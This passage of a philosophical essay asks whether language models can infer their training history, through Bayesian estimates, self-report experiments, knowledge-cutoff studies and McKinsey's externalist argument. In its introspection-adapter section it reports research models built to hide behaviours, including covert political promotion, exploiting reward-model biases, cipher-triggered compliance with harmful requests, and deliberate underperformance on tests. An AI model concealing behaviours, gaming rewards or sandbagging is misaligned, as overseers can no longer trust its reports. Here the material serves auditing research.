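Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference tuning, uses a reward model to steer training towards outputs that people prefer. Most models trained this way give answers that people like, so the first premise is reasonable.

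McKinsey's argument, in Boghossian's version, is a modus ponens ("if P, then Q; P; so Q"): if I have the concept of water, then E holds; I have the concept; so E holds. The RLHF example makes the mistake of affirming the consequent. Its premises are "if this system had RLHF, its outputs are preference-aligned" and "its outputs are preference-aligned", and the conclusion is "this system had RLHF". "If Rex is a dog, Rex has four legs; Rex has four legs; so Rex is a dog" is invalid for the same reason, since Rex might be a cat.

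The argument would be valid if RLHF alone produced such outputs, but other methods do too. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) lists some of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no explicit reward model, and Constitutional AI replaces human labels with model-generated critiques. Developers can also fine-tune a model on good answers written by people or other models.

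Since the conclusion in the example says "likely", it is fairer to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation, also called abduction. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, illustrate this with a wet lawn. The wet grass suggests rain, but if the day has been dry and there is a sprinkler on the lawn, the sprinkler is a better explanation. The RLHF argument then becomes:

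1. My outputs are consistently of the kind that people prefer.
2. RLHF would explain this.
3. No other explanation is as good, given what I know about how developers train models.
4. So my developers probably used RLHF.

The third line is the hardest to support, and the original example has no equivalent of it. DPO would explain the outputs about as well as RLHF, so a model that knew of both would have to know how often developers use each to infer which one it was trained with. It could more safely conclude that its developers had used *some* method that rewards or imitates answers people like.

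### The inference in numbers

Suppose a model finds that it tends to choose risky bets, and considers whether its developers fine-tuned it on a particular set of gambling examples. Call the fine-tuning F and the behaviour B. Suppose that one model in a hundred has had this fine-tuning, that 80 per cent of those models choose risky bets, and that 5 per cent of the others do so as well. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the fine-tuning once the model has observed the behaviour:

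P(F | B) = P(B | F) × P(F) / [P(B | F) × P(F) + P(B | not-F) × P(not-F)]

= (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 models have had the fine-tuning. Of those 100, 80 choose risky bets, as do 495 of the other 9,900. If a model's only evidence about its training is that it chooses risky bets, the probability that it had the fine-tuning is 80 in 575, or about 14%. The behaviour is strong evidence, because it is 16 times as probable with the fine-tuning as without it, but the fine-tuning is so rare that the model probably did not have it.

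Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change | Probability of the fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.14 |
| One model in ten has had the fine-tuning | 0.64 |
| The fine-tuning always produces the behaviour | 0.17 |
| Only 0.5 per cent of other models show the behaviour | 0.62 |
| 40 per cent of other models show the behaviour | 0.02 |
| The model observes a second, independent behaviour with the same probabilities | 0.72 |

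Whether the fine-tuning produces the behaviour 80 per cent of the time or always matters much less than how often the behaviour occurs without the fine-tuning, which the RLHF example doesn't specify. If the behaviour never occurred without it, the probability that a system showing the behaviour had been fine-tuned would be 1, however rare the fine-tuning was. The behaviour would then require the fine-tuning, just as the dependence premise says that having a concept requires E.

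Unexpected causes of a behaviour are easy to overlook, and each one makes the behaviour more common among other models. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), for example, researchers trained ten open models on reactions written as if by someone with a certain belief about themselves. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable often answered "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly, roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone with the opposite belief. A model that noticed itself doing this might wrongly conclude that its developers had trained it to be careful about facts. The paper also cites evidence that traits can pass from one model to another through data that never mention them.

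A second, independent behaviour adds a lot of evidence about a model's training, but behaviours are often not independent. If one narrow kind of training changes a model's behaviour in many areas, ten odd habits may be little more evidence than one.

The calculation also assumes that the model is right about how it behaves. Suppose its only evidence is its self-report, and that models report a taste for risk 70 per cent of the time when they have one and 30 per cent of the time when they don't. The report is then about twice as probable with the fine-tuning as without it, so it raises the probability of the fine-tuning from 0.01 to only about 0.02. Real self-reports may be even less reliable, since Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between models' general self-descriptions and their measured behaviour.

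### Hidden facts in scattered training data

A model infers something about its training from its behaviour when the behaviour leads it to a conclusion about what caused it. A model can describe its behaviour correctly without making this inference. It can also name the right cause only because its training text often mentions how developers train chatbots. The published experiments differ in which of these they test.

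*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024), an early study, tested whether models could work out a fact that no single training document stated. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added some error to the distances. When they later asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right answer, such as Paris, 56 per cent of the time, without writing out any reasoning or seeing any distances in the prompt.

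In another task, they trained models on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models often failed to state the right figure, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin assigned a higher probability to the answer "0.8". The researchers could use those probabilities to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

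These models found a hidden explanation for their evidence, as when the location of Paris explains the distances. But the explanation was a fact about geography or coins, not about how the model came to behave as it does. The models also had the training data themselves as evidence, whereas a model that reasons from its own dispositions has only the effects of training.

A third task was closer to a question about training history. The researchers picked two functions from a list of five, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and trained a model on examples of inputs and outputs without naming the functions. They then asked the model to choose the pair of functions from a list. The model scored low, though above the baseline. Even a perfect score would have been ambiguous, because the functions used in training are also the ones the model now computes. A model could answer correctly by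 reporting what it does, without inferring how it came to do it.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. Both models are now old, and current models would probably do better still.

### Describing a trained-in disposition

The example of the risky bets comes from an experiment in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without describing it, and found that the models could then describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the earlier paper's set-ups with open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying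 it first.

The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They counted 100 per cent of the answers about risk as correct self-descriptions, 85 per cent of those about code, and 66 or 56 per cent of those about the game, depending on the secret word. They got these results by training a tiny number of extra weights in a single layer.

In one of their questions about risk, they first told the model "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way" when choosing between lotteries, then asked which way that was. Since the model was given the cause and only had to identify the disposition, a model that answered "risky" had not worked out that anyone had fine-tuned it. None of the other sample questions is about training.

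It is also doubtful that the models reached their self-descriptions by observing their own choices. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many experiments like these, fine-tuning in effect adds one constant vector to the network's internal activity, much as Lindsey did when injecting concepts. The vector steers the network towards a general concept, such as risk. Bozoukov and colleagues confirmed this for the code and the game. When they replaced the fine-tuning with a single added vector, the share of correct self-descriptions stayed about the same.

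So the same push may make the model more likely to choose the gamble and more likely to output the word "risky". The choice and the report would then have a common cause, and neither would be evidence for the other. Similarly, a fever can make a man's cheeks red and make him feel hot, and he doesn't need a mirror to know that he feels hot. This wouldn't make the report less accurate, but the model would not have taken even the first step of the explanatory inference, which is to treat its behaviour as something to explain.

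Further evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who trained a model to make choices for invented characters, such as which washing machine a character would buy. Each character gave a fixed weight to each of five features, such as noise and price, but the training data never stated the weights. Partway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. In models whose reports were accurate, the choices and the reports depended on more similar parts of the network. The researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so the models could not have inferred the weights from choices visible in the same conversation.

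Agarwal's experiment shows that a model can acquire a disposition without being able to report it when asked. Agarwal trained a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training examples were the model's own recipes with substitutes for these ingredients, and none mentioned a rule. When Agarwal then asked which ingredients the model would personally use for each of 100 new dishes, the share of answers that left out all five rose from 4 per cent to 90 per cent. But when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, the average number of the five that it named fell from 0.48 to 0.16. A second model, which Agarwal trained with a reward for leaving the ingredients out, named an average of 0.07.

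The untrained model did not have the constraint, so Agarwal's description of training as eroding an ability to report constraints is not quite right about the starting point. When the untrained model named butter as something it would avoid, it was usually wrong about itself. The more telling result is that the score should have risen towards five after training and did not, probably because training made the model less likely to output the words at all. The trained model also named the banned ingredients much less often when asked what a professional chef would use.

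The trained model could, however, describe its own habits with some accuracy. Its answers about what it would use correctly predicted whether each ingredient would appear in its recipes 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall. It could therefore have inferred its disposition from its own ingredient lists, as anyone else could. One of Agarwal's questions told the model that it had been through some training, but nobody asked it to work out why it used olive oil where cooks otherwise use butter.

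### Training models to report on themselves

Untrained self-reports are unreliable, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve them in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or making errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each version, to make the versions describe their own behaviour. Finally, they added the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

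They tested it on 56 models that developers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI agent investigating these models succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

In two further tests, models with the adapter reported some of their dispositions but not what explained them. The first test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which it did through 52 habits. It admitted to 16 of these with the adapter and two without it, but never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, which would have explained all 52. For the second test, the researchers made nine models that would comply with harmful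 requests written in cipher. With the adapter, the models often revealed that they no longer refused harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in the users' half of the training examples, which the models had not learned to produce.

With the adapter attached, models also often report behaviours they do not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. For example, two models that were deliberately underperforming on tests reported something of the sort in 33 per cent of their answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for models that were not underperforming. Such a report is only about twice as likely when it is true as when it is false, which is close to the ratio for the unreliable self-report in the calculation about risky bets. The adapter is still useful to an auditor, who can ask many questions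 and check the answers against the model's behaviour, but a model that relied on one such answer would learn very little about its training.

### Working out which chatbot one is

Imran and colleagues came closest to testing the explanatory inference. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' responses. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which it appeared to have answered questions in German, and asked it for its name.

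Before seeing any answers in German, the model called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time. After seeing at least one, it did so at least 84 per cent of the time. We would expect this change if German answers were about five and a half times as probable from Pangolin as from anything else. The model moved in the right direction, but an ideal reasoner would probably have moved further, because ordinary chatbots rarely answer English questions in German.

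In this case, the model used a behaviour, together with knowledge it had picked up in training, as evidence for something that would explain the behaviour. But the researchers had another model write the German answers, so the answers were not evidence of the tested model's own dispositions. Imran and colleagues also suggest a simpler mechanism, in which training had linked the name "Pangolin" to the idea of answering in German, and seeing German brought up the name without any reasoning. The result did not hold for the other two chatbots or for the smaller GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o saw answers full of words beginning with vowels, it became *less* likely to call itself Axolotl.

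A second experiment instilled a real disposition by fine-tuning GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. The researchers asked the model for its name after each round. For the first five rounds, it gave its name as Axolotl more often than it had at the start. From the sixth round on, it did so less often, although its behaviour by then was more like Axolotl's than ever. If the model had been inferring its identity from its behaviour, its confidence should have grown. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the descriptions as it learned from the new examples. Either way, the model only had to identify which chatbot it was, and it had already been given a description of the right one. It did not have to work out what training it had been through.

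### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing about the world. The model could in principle infer this fact about its training history from what it knows. If it can name the winners of sports events up to a certain spring and none after that, its data probably end around then. It would have to allow for thin coverage of the last few months, even in a complete collection of text, because people keep writing about events for years.

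In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared models' own answers with a measurement of this kind. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which its accuracy dropped sharply. Some models' accuracy dropped twice, perhaps because their developers trained them in stages.

| Model | Cutoff the model gave | Developer's cutoff | Drops in accuracy |
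|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2021 | August 2023 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

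GPT-OSS-120B's answer is about two years earlier than the drop in its accuracy. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it to be cautious about what it knows, or that it may be bad at assessing itself. It seems at least as likely that GPT-OSS-120B was repeating a date that was common in its training text about other chatbots. September 2021 was the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, and the web is full of conversations in which older chatbots give that date.

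Llama 3.3 made a different mistake. It gave exactly the cutoff date its developer states, although its accuracy fell for events months before that date. This suggests that it got the date from its developer, through its training or its prompt, and not from its own knowledge of events. An answer that matches the developer's date therefore doesn't prove that the model inferred the date.

The cutoff dates developers state are not always reliable either. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while user preference data collected later can contain a little information about more recent events. Models' answers sometimes reflect events up to a few months after the stated date.

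A model that tried to infer its cutoff would also need to know what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest rates. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76 per cent of the facts that a model could not easily guess from the previous month's figure, but it claimed to know only 38 per cent of the whole set. It chose the right answer for 61 per cent of the facts it said it did not know, when guessing would have given about 27 per cent. When the researchers told it to answer as if the date were earlier, its claims to know an outcome fell from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed.

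GPT-5's claims to know these facts did at least stop in the same quarter that its accuracy fell. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after the middle of 2021, but it still claimed to know those dated up to early 2023. Pęzik and colleagues had found that the same model could answer questions about news from 2023. The two results are compatible, since news stories are much easier to remember than monthly financial figures. But they show how a model could go wrong if it inferred that it had no training data after 2021 because it knew no share prices after 2021. It would be ignoring how likely it was to have forgotten those prices, or never to have learned them, even if they had been in the data.

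### Recognising training data

A model might also infer that a passage must have been in its training data because it can complete the passage word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested how reliable this inference is. The researchers found passages that a model could complete, removed them from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete 40 per cent of them.

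For passages like these, a correct completion is at most two and a half times as likely when the passage was in the training data as when it was not. If the model starts from even odds, a correct completion should raise its probability that the passage was in the data to no more than about 0.71. This limit would be higher for a long, unpredictable passage and lower for a list or a legal formula.

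Telling whether a text was in a large model's training data is also hard for outsiders who can measure exactly how probable the model finds each word. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that in a careful evaluation, most tests for this barely beat a coin flip. Some appeared to do better only because the texts in the training data differed from the others in date or style, and the tests could succeed by detecting that difference. These tests don't involve questioning the model, but the results suggest that there may be little for it to recognise in most of the text it has learned from.

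### Telling two kinds of training apart

None of these experiments asked a model to choose between different kinds of training that would produce the same behaviour. Agarwal's recipes would make a good test, because fine-tuning on corrected recipes and training with a reward both led models to leave out the banned ingredients about 90 per cent of the time. That behaviour therefore doesn't show which method was used. But the methods had different side effects. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use for a dish, the model trained on recipes named at least one banned ingredient 36 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the model trained with a reward.

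Suppose a model knows these results, knows that its developers used one of the two methods, and thinks both equally likely. It answers the question about the chef for ten dishes and finds that it never named a banned ingredient. If the ten answers are independent, this result is about 19 times as probable with reward training as with the other method. The model should then be about 95 per cent confident that its developers used a reward, and it would have inferred this cause from its own disposition.

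To make this inference, the model would need Agarwal's measurements and a record of its own answers, and anyone else who had both could draw the same conclusion. The model might not even be the best one to make it. Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do next. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for an analyst with the same record.

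## What McKinsey's inference would tell a model about its training

A model can draw specific conclusions about its training from its dispositions, but they are only probable. McKinsey's deduction would let it reach a conclusion with certainty if it knew both premises.

Nobody appears to have published McKinsey's deduction with a language model as the reasoner, so the comparison of cases below is new and has not faced any critics. Some papers come close. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) discusses Putnam's vat argument as applied to a simulated mind. On this argument, "computer simulation" would mean something different inside a simulation, so nobody who said "I am a computer simulation" could be right. The paper replies that "computer simulation" is a generic term, unlike the natural-kind term "brain", so it means the same to a simulated mind as to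 anyone else. The same seems true of "training data", because any text engineers use to adjust a network's weights is training data, whatever it is about.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) applies Putnam's story to language models to argue that their words lack a connection to the world. If that is right, the self-knowledge premise is false and the deduction cannot start. Chalmers comes closest to the present question in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). Chalmers describes a Twin Earth case for two thinkers whose only contact with the world is through language, and sees no obvious reason why language models, if they can refer at all, should be different. But Chalmers does not ask what such a thinker could deduce about where its text came from.

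### Four training histories

Consider four text-only models:

- The *Earth model* learned from text by people who drink water and swim in it.
- The *student model* learned only from text that the Earth model generated.
- The *chemists' model* learned from text written on a planet without water. The people there know about hydrogen and oxygen and have worked out that H2O could exist. They also share an illusion that it fills their lakes.
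- The *novelists' model* learned from one gigantic work of fiction. Its authors lived in a world without water, hydrogen or oxygen, and made up a planet where people drink and analyse a liquid called "water".

The chemists and the novelists produced exactly the same text as the people of Earth by an enormous coincidence, so the three models trained on these texts can be identical. The student model has different weights but gives the same outputs about water. All four models answer yes when asked whether they have the concept of water.

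For a text-only model, the external condition E is that its training data descend at least partly from thinkers who had encountered water, had the concept of water without encountering it, or had other concepts from which the model could form that concept.

| Model | Had anyone behind its text encountered water? | Does E hold? | Does it have the concept of water? | Does it say that it does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
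| Earth model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Student model | Yes, but further back | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Chemists' model | No | Yes | Yes, if Burge is right | Yes |
| Novelists' model | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

These verdicts assume that a network can acquire a concept from text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that borrowing a word's reference requires an intention that models lack. If so, even the Earth model may lack the concept, although E is still true of it. The student model is then even less likely to have the concept, because the text it learned from was already meaningless. On Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative reference, however, that text could still refer to water.

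The chemists' model shows why E has to be so weak. Thorpe and Wright, in their version of McKinsey's argument, draw the stronger conclusion that someone in your speech community has had contact with water. This conclusion would distinguish the Earth model from the chemists' model, but it does not follow if the chemists' model also has the concept of water.

The novelists' model is the hardest to judge. Real H2O fits the story perfectly, but on Kripke's account of unicorns, that would not make the story about H2O. This holds only if the novelists invented the physics as well as the liquid. If their word "proton" referred to real protons, then their word "hydrogen", meaning the element with one proton, would refer to real hydrogen, and they would have hypothesised H2O without realising it.

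Chalmers's discussion of "pure thinkers", minds with no senses or inputs, raises a further doubt. He thinks a pure thinker could still form hypotheses about unnamed quantities that stand in certain lawful relations. If such an abstract description were enough for the concept of water, the novelists' model could have the concept, but so could a mind that had never received any text, and the dependence premise would be false. However, Chalmers holds that the concept of water requires an appropriate connection to water, and that a descriptive substitute could arguably play only some of the concept's roles. This supports the "probably not" in the table.

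### How little the conclusion says

The model's conclusion, E, lists alternatives for who was involved at some point in producing its text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that designers' intentions can give a model's words their meaning. If so, the list would be longer.

Each added option makes the conclusion more likely to be true but less informative. One standard measure of the information in a claim is −log₂ p bits, where p is the claim's prior probability. If a model is already 99.9 per cent confident of E, becoming certain of it would give the model about 0.0014 bits. Learning which of eight equally likely years its training data end in would give it 3 bits, about 2,000 times as much.

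E is true of a model trained on most of the internet, and it would also be true of one trained on a small collection of letters. A model therefore couldn't infer from E which documents its developers used, who wrote them, when, or in what proportions they were mixed. E would hold whether the developers mixed text from Earth and Twin Earth equally or in a ratio of one to a hundred. The ratio would affect what "water" means to the model, though there may be no definite answer to that. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained on diverse data may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate.

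E also implies nothing about rewards, because a model can satisfy it whether developers only pretrained it or also rewarded it for millions of answers. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that reference requires a suitable selection history, a model that had the concept of water could conclude that some stage of its training had selected for carrying information about the world. It still could not tell whether that stage was next-token prediction or training on human ratings.

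Names might support more specific conclusions. Chalmers suggests that having the concept of Barack Obama arguably requires a causal connection to Obama, which a text-only thinker could get from sentences about him. A model with this concept could deduce that its text comes partly from people with some connection to Obama. If it also assumes that Obama was born in 1961, it can conclude that some of its text was written after 1961. But his birth year is an empirical premise, so the model could not work out this date a priori. It would also have to know that "Obama" names a real person and not a character in a novel.

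A model might infer something much more specific than E from knowing one of its own dispositions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 questions so that it would give a randomly chosen label as the first or second word of its answer. The model could then predict the labels when asked questions that had not appeared in the training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the researchers made this easier by letting it output only the 50 possible labels. A model that knew it was about to begin an answer with an arbitrary word could reasonably suspect that someone had trained it to do so. This conclusion would be only probable, since an instruction in the prompt might have the same effect, and the experiment did not test whether the model could draw it. The paper explains the model's predictions by suggesting that it learned to treat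 the answer to a prompt as also answering questions about that prompt.

A model could not work out from its dispositions whether it was the Earth model, the chemists' model or the novelists' model either, because all three behave identically. It would have to consider which of those histories was likely to produce such text. Chalmers thinks that a text-only thinker could do something like this by noticing patterns in its inputs and forming theories about the world that produces them. Many authors agree about how water boils, freezes and leaks through roofs, and a world with water explains their agreement far better than a coincidence among novelists does. This is ordinary empirical reasoning, and it supports a more useful conclusion than the deduction does.

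### When the model is the reasoner

The model bases the self-knowledge premise on its sense that it has the concept of water, or on whatever in a network corresponds to such a sense. The Earth model and the novelists' model are identical, so if one has this sense, both do. A model that seriously doubted E could not still treat the sense as a sign that it had the concept. By Wright's test of open-mindedness, the deduction therefore gives the model no new support for E.

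The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related account of transmission failure by Marc Alspector-Kelly. You cannot find out whether an informant is sincere by asking her, because she would say yes either way. The same problem arises when a model checks whether it has the concept of water, since the novelists' model would also answer yes.

A further problem is that a model may only be imitating the way people in its training text describe their own states, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) and Lindsey warn. Oscar and Dry Oscar, by contrast, report on something going on in them. The chemists' and the novelists' texts contain the same descriptions as the Earth text, so all the models might say they have the concept even if none had any inner sense of it.

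The model's answer is some evidence about its training, because a network trained on random characters would not have produced it. Someone who knows how rarely fluent text arises by accident can infer that the training data probably came from thinkers. But any fluent sentence, including one about the weather, would support this inference equally well, whether or not the model has the concept of water.

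The model can be uncertain about its history and still know what it is thinking. Thorpe and Wright describe an eighteenth-century chemist who believes that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen but does not know in what proportions. He calls H2O "acqua" and H2O2 "hydra". When he thinks that water flows in the Thames, he knows what he is thinking, but he cannot tell by reflection that this is the same thought as the thought that acqua flows in the Thames. Similarly, the Earth model could describe all four training histories and know that it was thinking about water, but not be able to tell by reflection which history was its own.

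### When an investigator is the reasoner

Whether an argument transmits warrant depends on the basis for its premises, so someone else might be able to learn E from the same three lines. Suppose an engineer finds the weights of a text-only model on an old drive, with no record of its training. If she had grounds for saying that the model has the concept of water, and those grounds did not depend on E, she could learn E by deducing it. She would be like the person who identifies Jessica from her passport rather than her face.

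Those grounds are surprisingly hard to specify. If the engineer found the training documents, she might conclude from them that the model has the concept. But the documents would already show her that people wrote about water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees Jones kick a ball between two posts, infers that Jones has scored a goal, and concludes that a game of soccer is taking place. The kick was already evidence of a game, and it would still be evidence if Jones turned out to be offside. Similarly, the documents would support E even if the engineer later decided that models have no concepts, so she wouldn't need the deduction to support E.

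She could also test the model. Rhee observes that we cannot look inside other people's minds, so we judge what they refer to from their public performance: whether they use words properly, draw the right distinctions and accept corrections. Both the Earth model and the novelists' model would pass such tests. If she credits the model with the concept of water and not of some invented liquid, she is relying on its history, because she assumes that its text came from people who use "water" as she does. If she then found a note on the drive saying that the whole corpus was the novelists' fiction, she would have to withdraw her judgment, at least if she accepted the externalist's reasons for the dependence premise.

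Perhaps a different theory of content would give the engineer independent grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal theories, on which a concept gets its content from causal relations to things in the environment, from theories on which we assign content by interpreting a thinker in relation to surrounding objects, and from theories that appeal to the inferences in which the concept figures. On a causal theory, she would again have to rely on the training history. Interpretation looks more promising, because she could have the model help her repair a leaking kitchen tap and then judge that its word "water" is about the liquid on her floor, whatever text it learned from.

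But this judgment would also apply to the novelists' model if she used it in the same kitchen. That model would then have acquired the concept of water after its training, so the dependence premise, which says that the concept requires a certain kind of training data, would be false. Theories that rely only on inferences lead to the same result, since all four models make the same inferences about water. So when a theory requires the right history, the engineer's grounds for ascribing the concept usually depend on that history, and when a theory gives her independent grounds, she usually cannot use the first line of the argument.

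Testimony is an exception. Suppose the engineer has no opinion about where the model's training text came from, and a trustworthy colleague who once read the lost records tells her only that the model has the concept of water. If she accepts the dependence premise, she can deduce E, and the argument gives her her first reason to believe it. The model could do the same if its developer put that sentence in its prompt. The argument's value depends on the reasoner's basis for believing that the model has the concept, not on whether the reasoner is the model or somebody studying it. But the colleague had to know the history first, and neither the engineer nor the model would be reasoning from the armchair.

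### Whether the deduction is only idle

One could reply that none of this is a problem for real models. A large model has learned from an enormous number of documents that mention water, and from many that explain how developers train models on human text, so it has ample empirical evidence that water exists and that E is true. The deduction would be unnecessary but not absurd, because the model would already have excellent reason to believe its conclusion.

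This is right about the practical value of the deduction, but the evidence is less direct than it sounds. The novelists' model has exactly the same documents, and they mislead it. The Earth model's documents are good evidence only when combined with the claim that people hardly ever keep up a consistent fiction on such a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point by Duncan Pritchard about a visitor who sees zebras at the zoo. She is entitled to dismiss the possibility that they are disguised mules because she normally knows that such a disguise would be expensive, pointless and easy to detect. The Earth model can likewise dismiss the possibility that novelists made up its documents. Its reasons come from the same text, but people also have to rely on their senses to judge how reliable their senses are.

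However, the point about idleness does not answer McKinsey. Someone who already has one good reason to believe something can still get another from an argument, as the passenger who had already seen the sign at Newcastle did from the ticket inspector. McKinsey used a variable, E, for the external condition so that the argument would apply to every interesting form of externalism, including forms that require only contact with other speakers who have the concept. Even that very weak condition implies that there have been other thinkers. A solitary mind that wondered whether it was alone should not be able to find out by reflecting on its concept of water. It is just as strange that a model could do so, even though the model also has plenty of other evidence.

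The abundance of evidence helps only if the self-knowledge premise depends on it, as it plausibly does for a text-only model. The Earth model can reasonably believe that "water" expresses a concept of a real liquid because so much of what it has learned fits together. But then its warrant for the premise is partly empirical, as McKinsey would expect, and it has no armchair knowledge from which to deduce E.

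The deduction would be more useful for a word that appeared in only a few training documents, since the model would have little other evidence about where the word came from. But the model would be in the same position as Oscar with "brell", and a few mentions are a poor reason to think that a word names anything.
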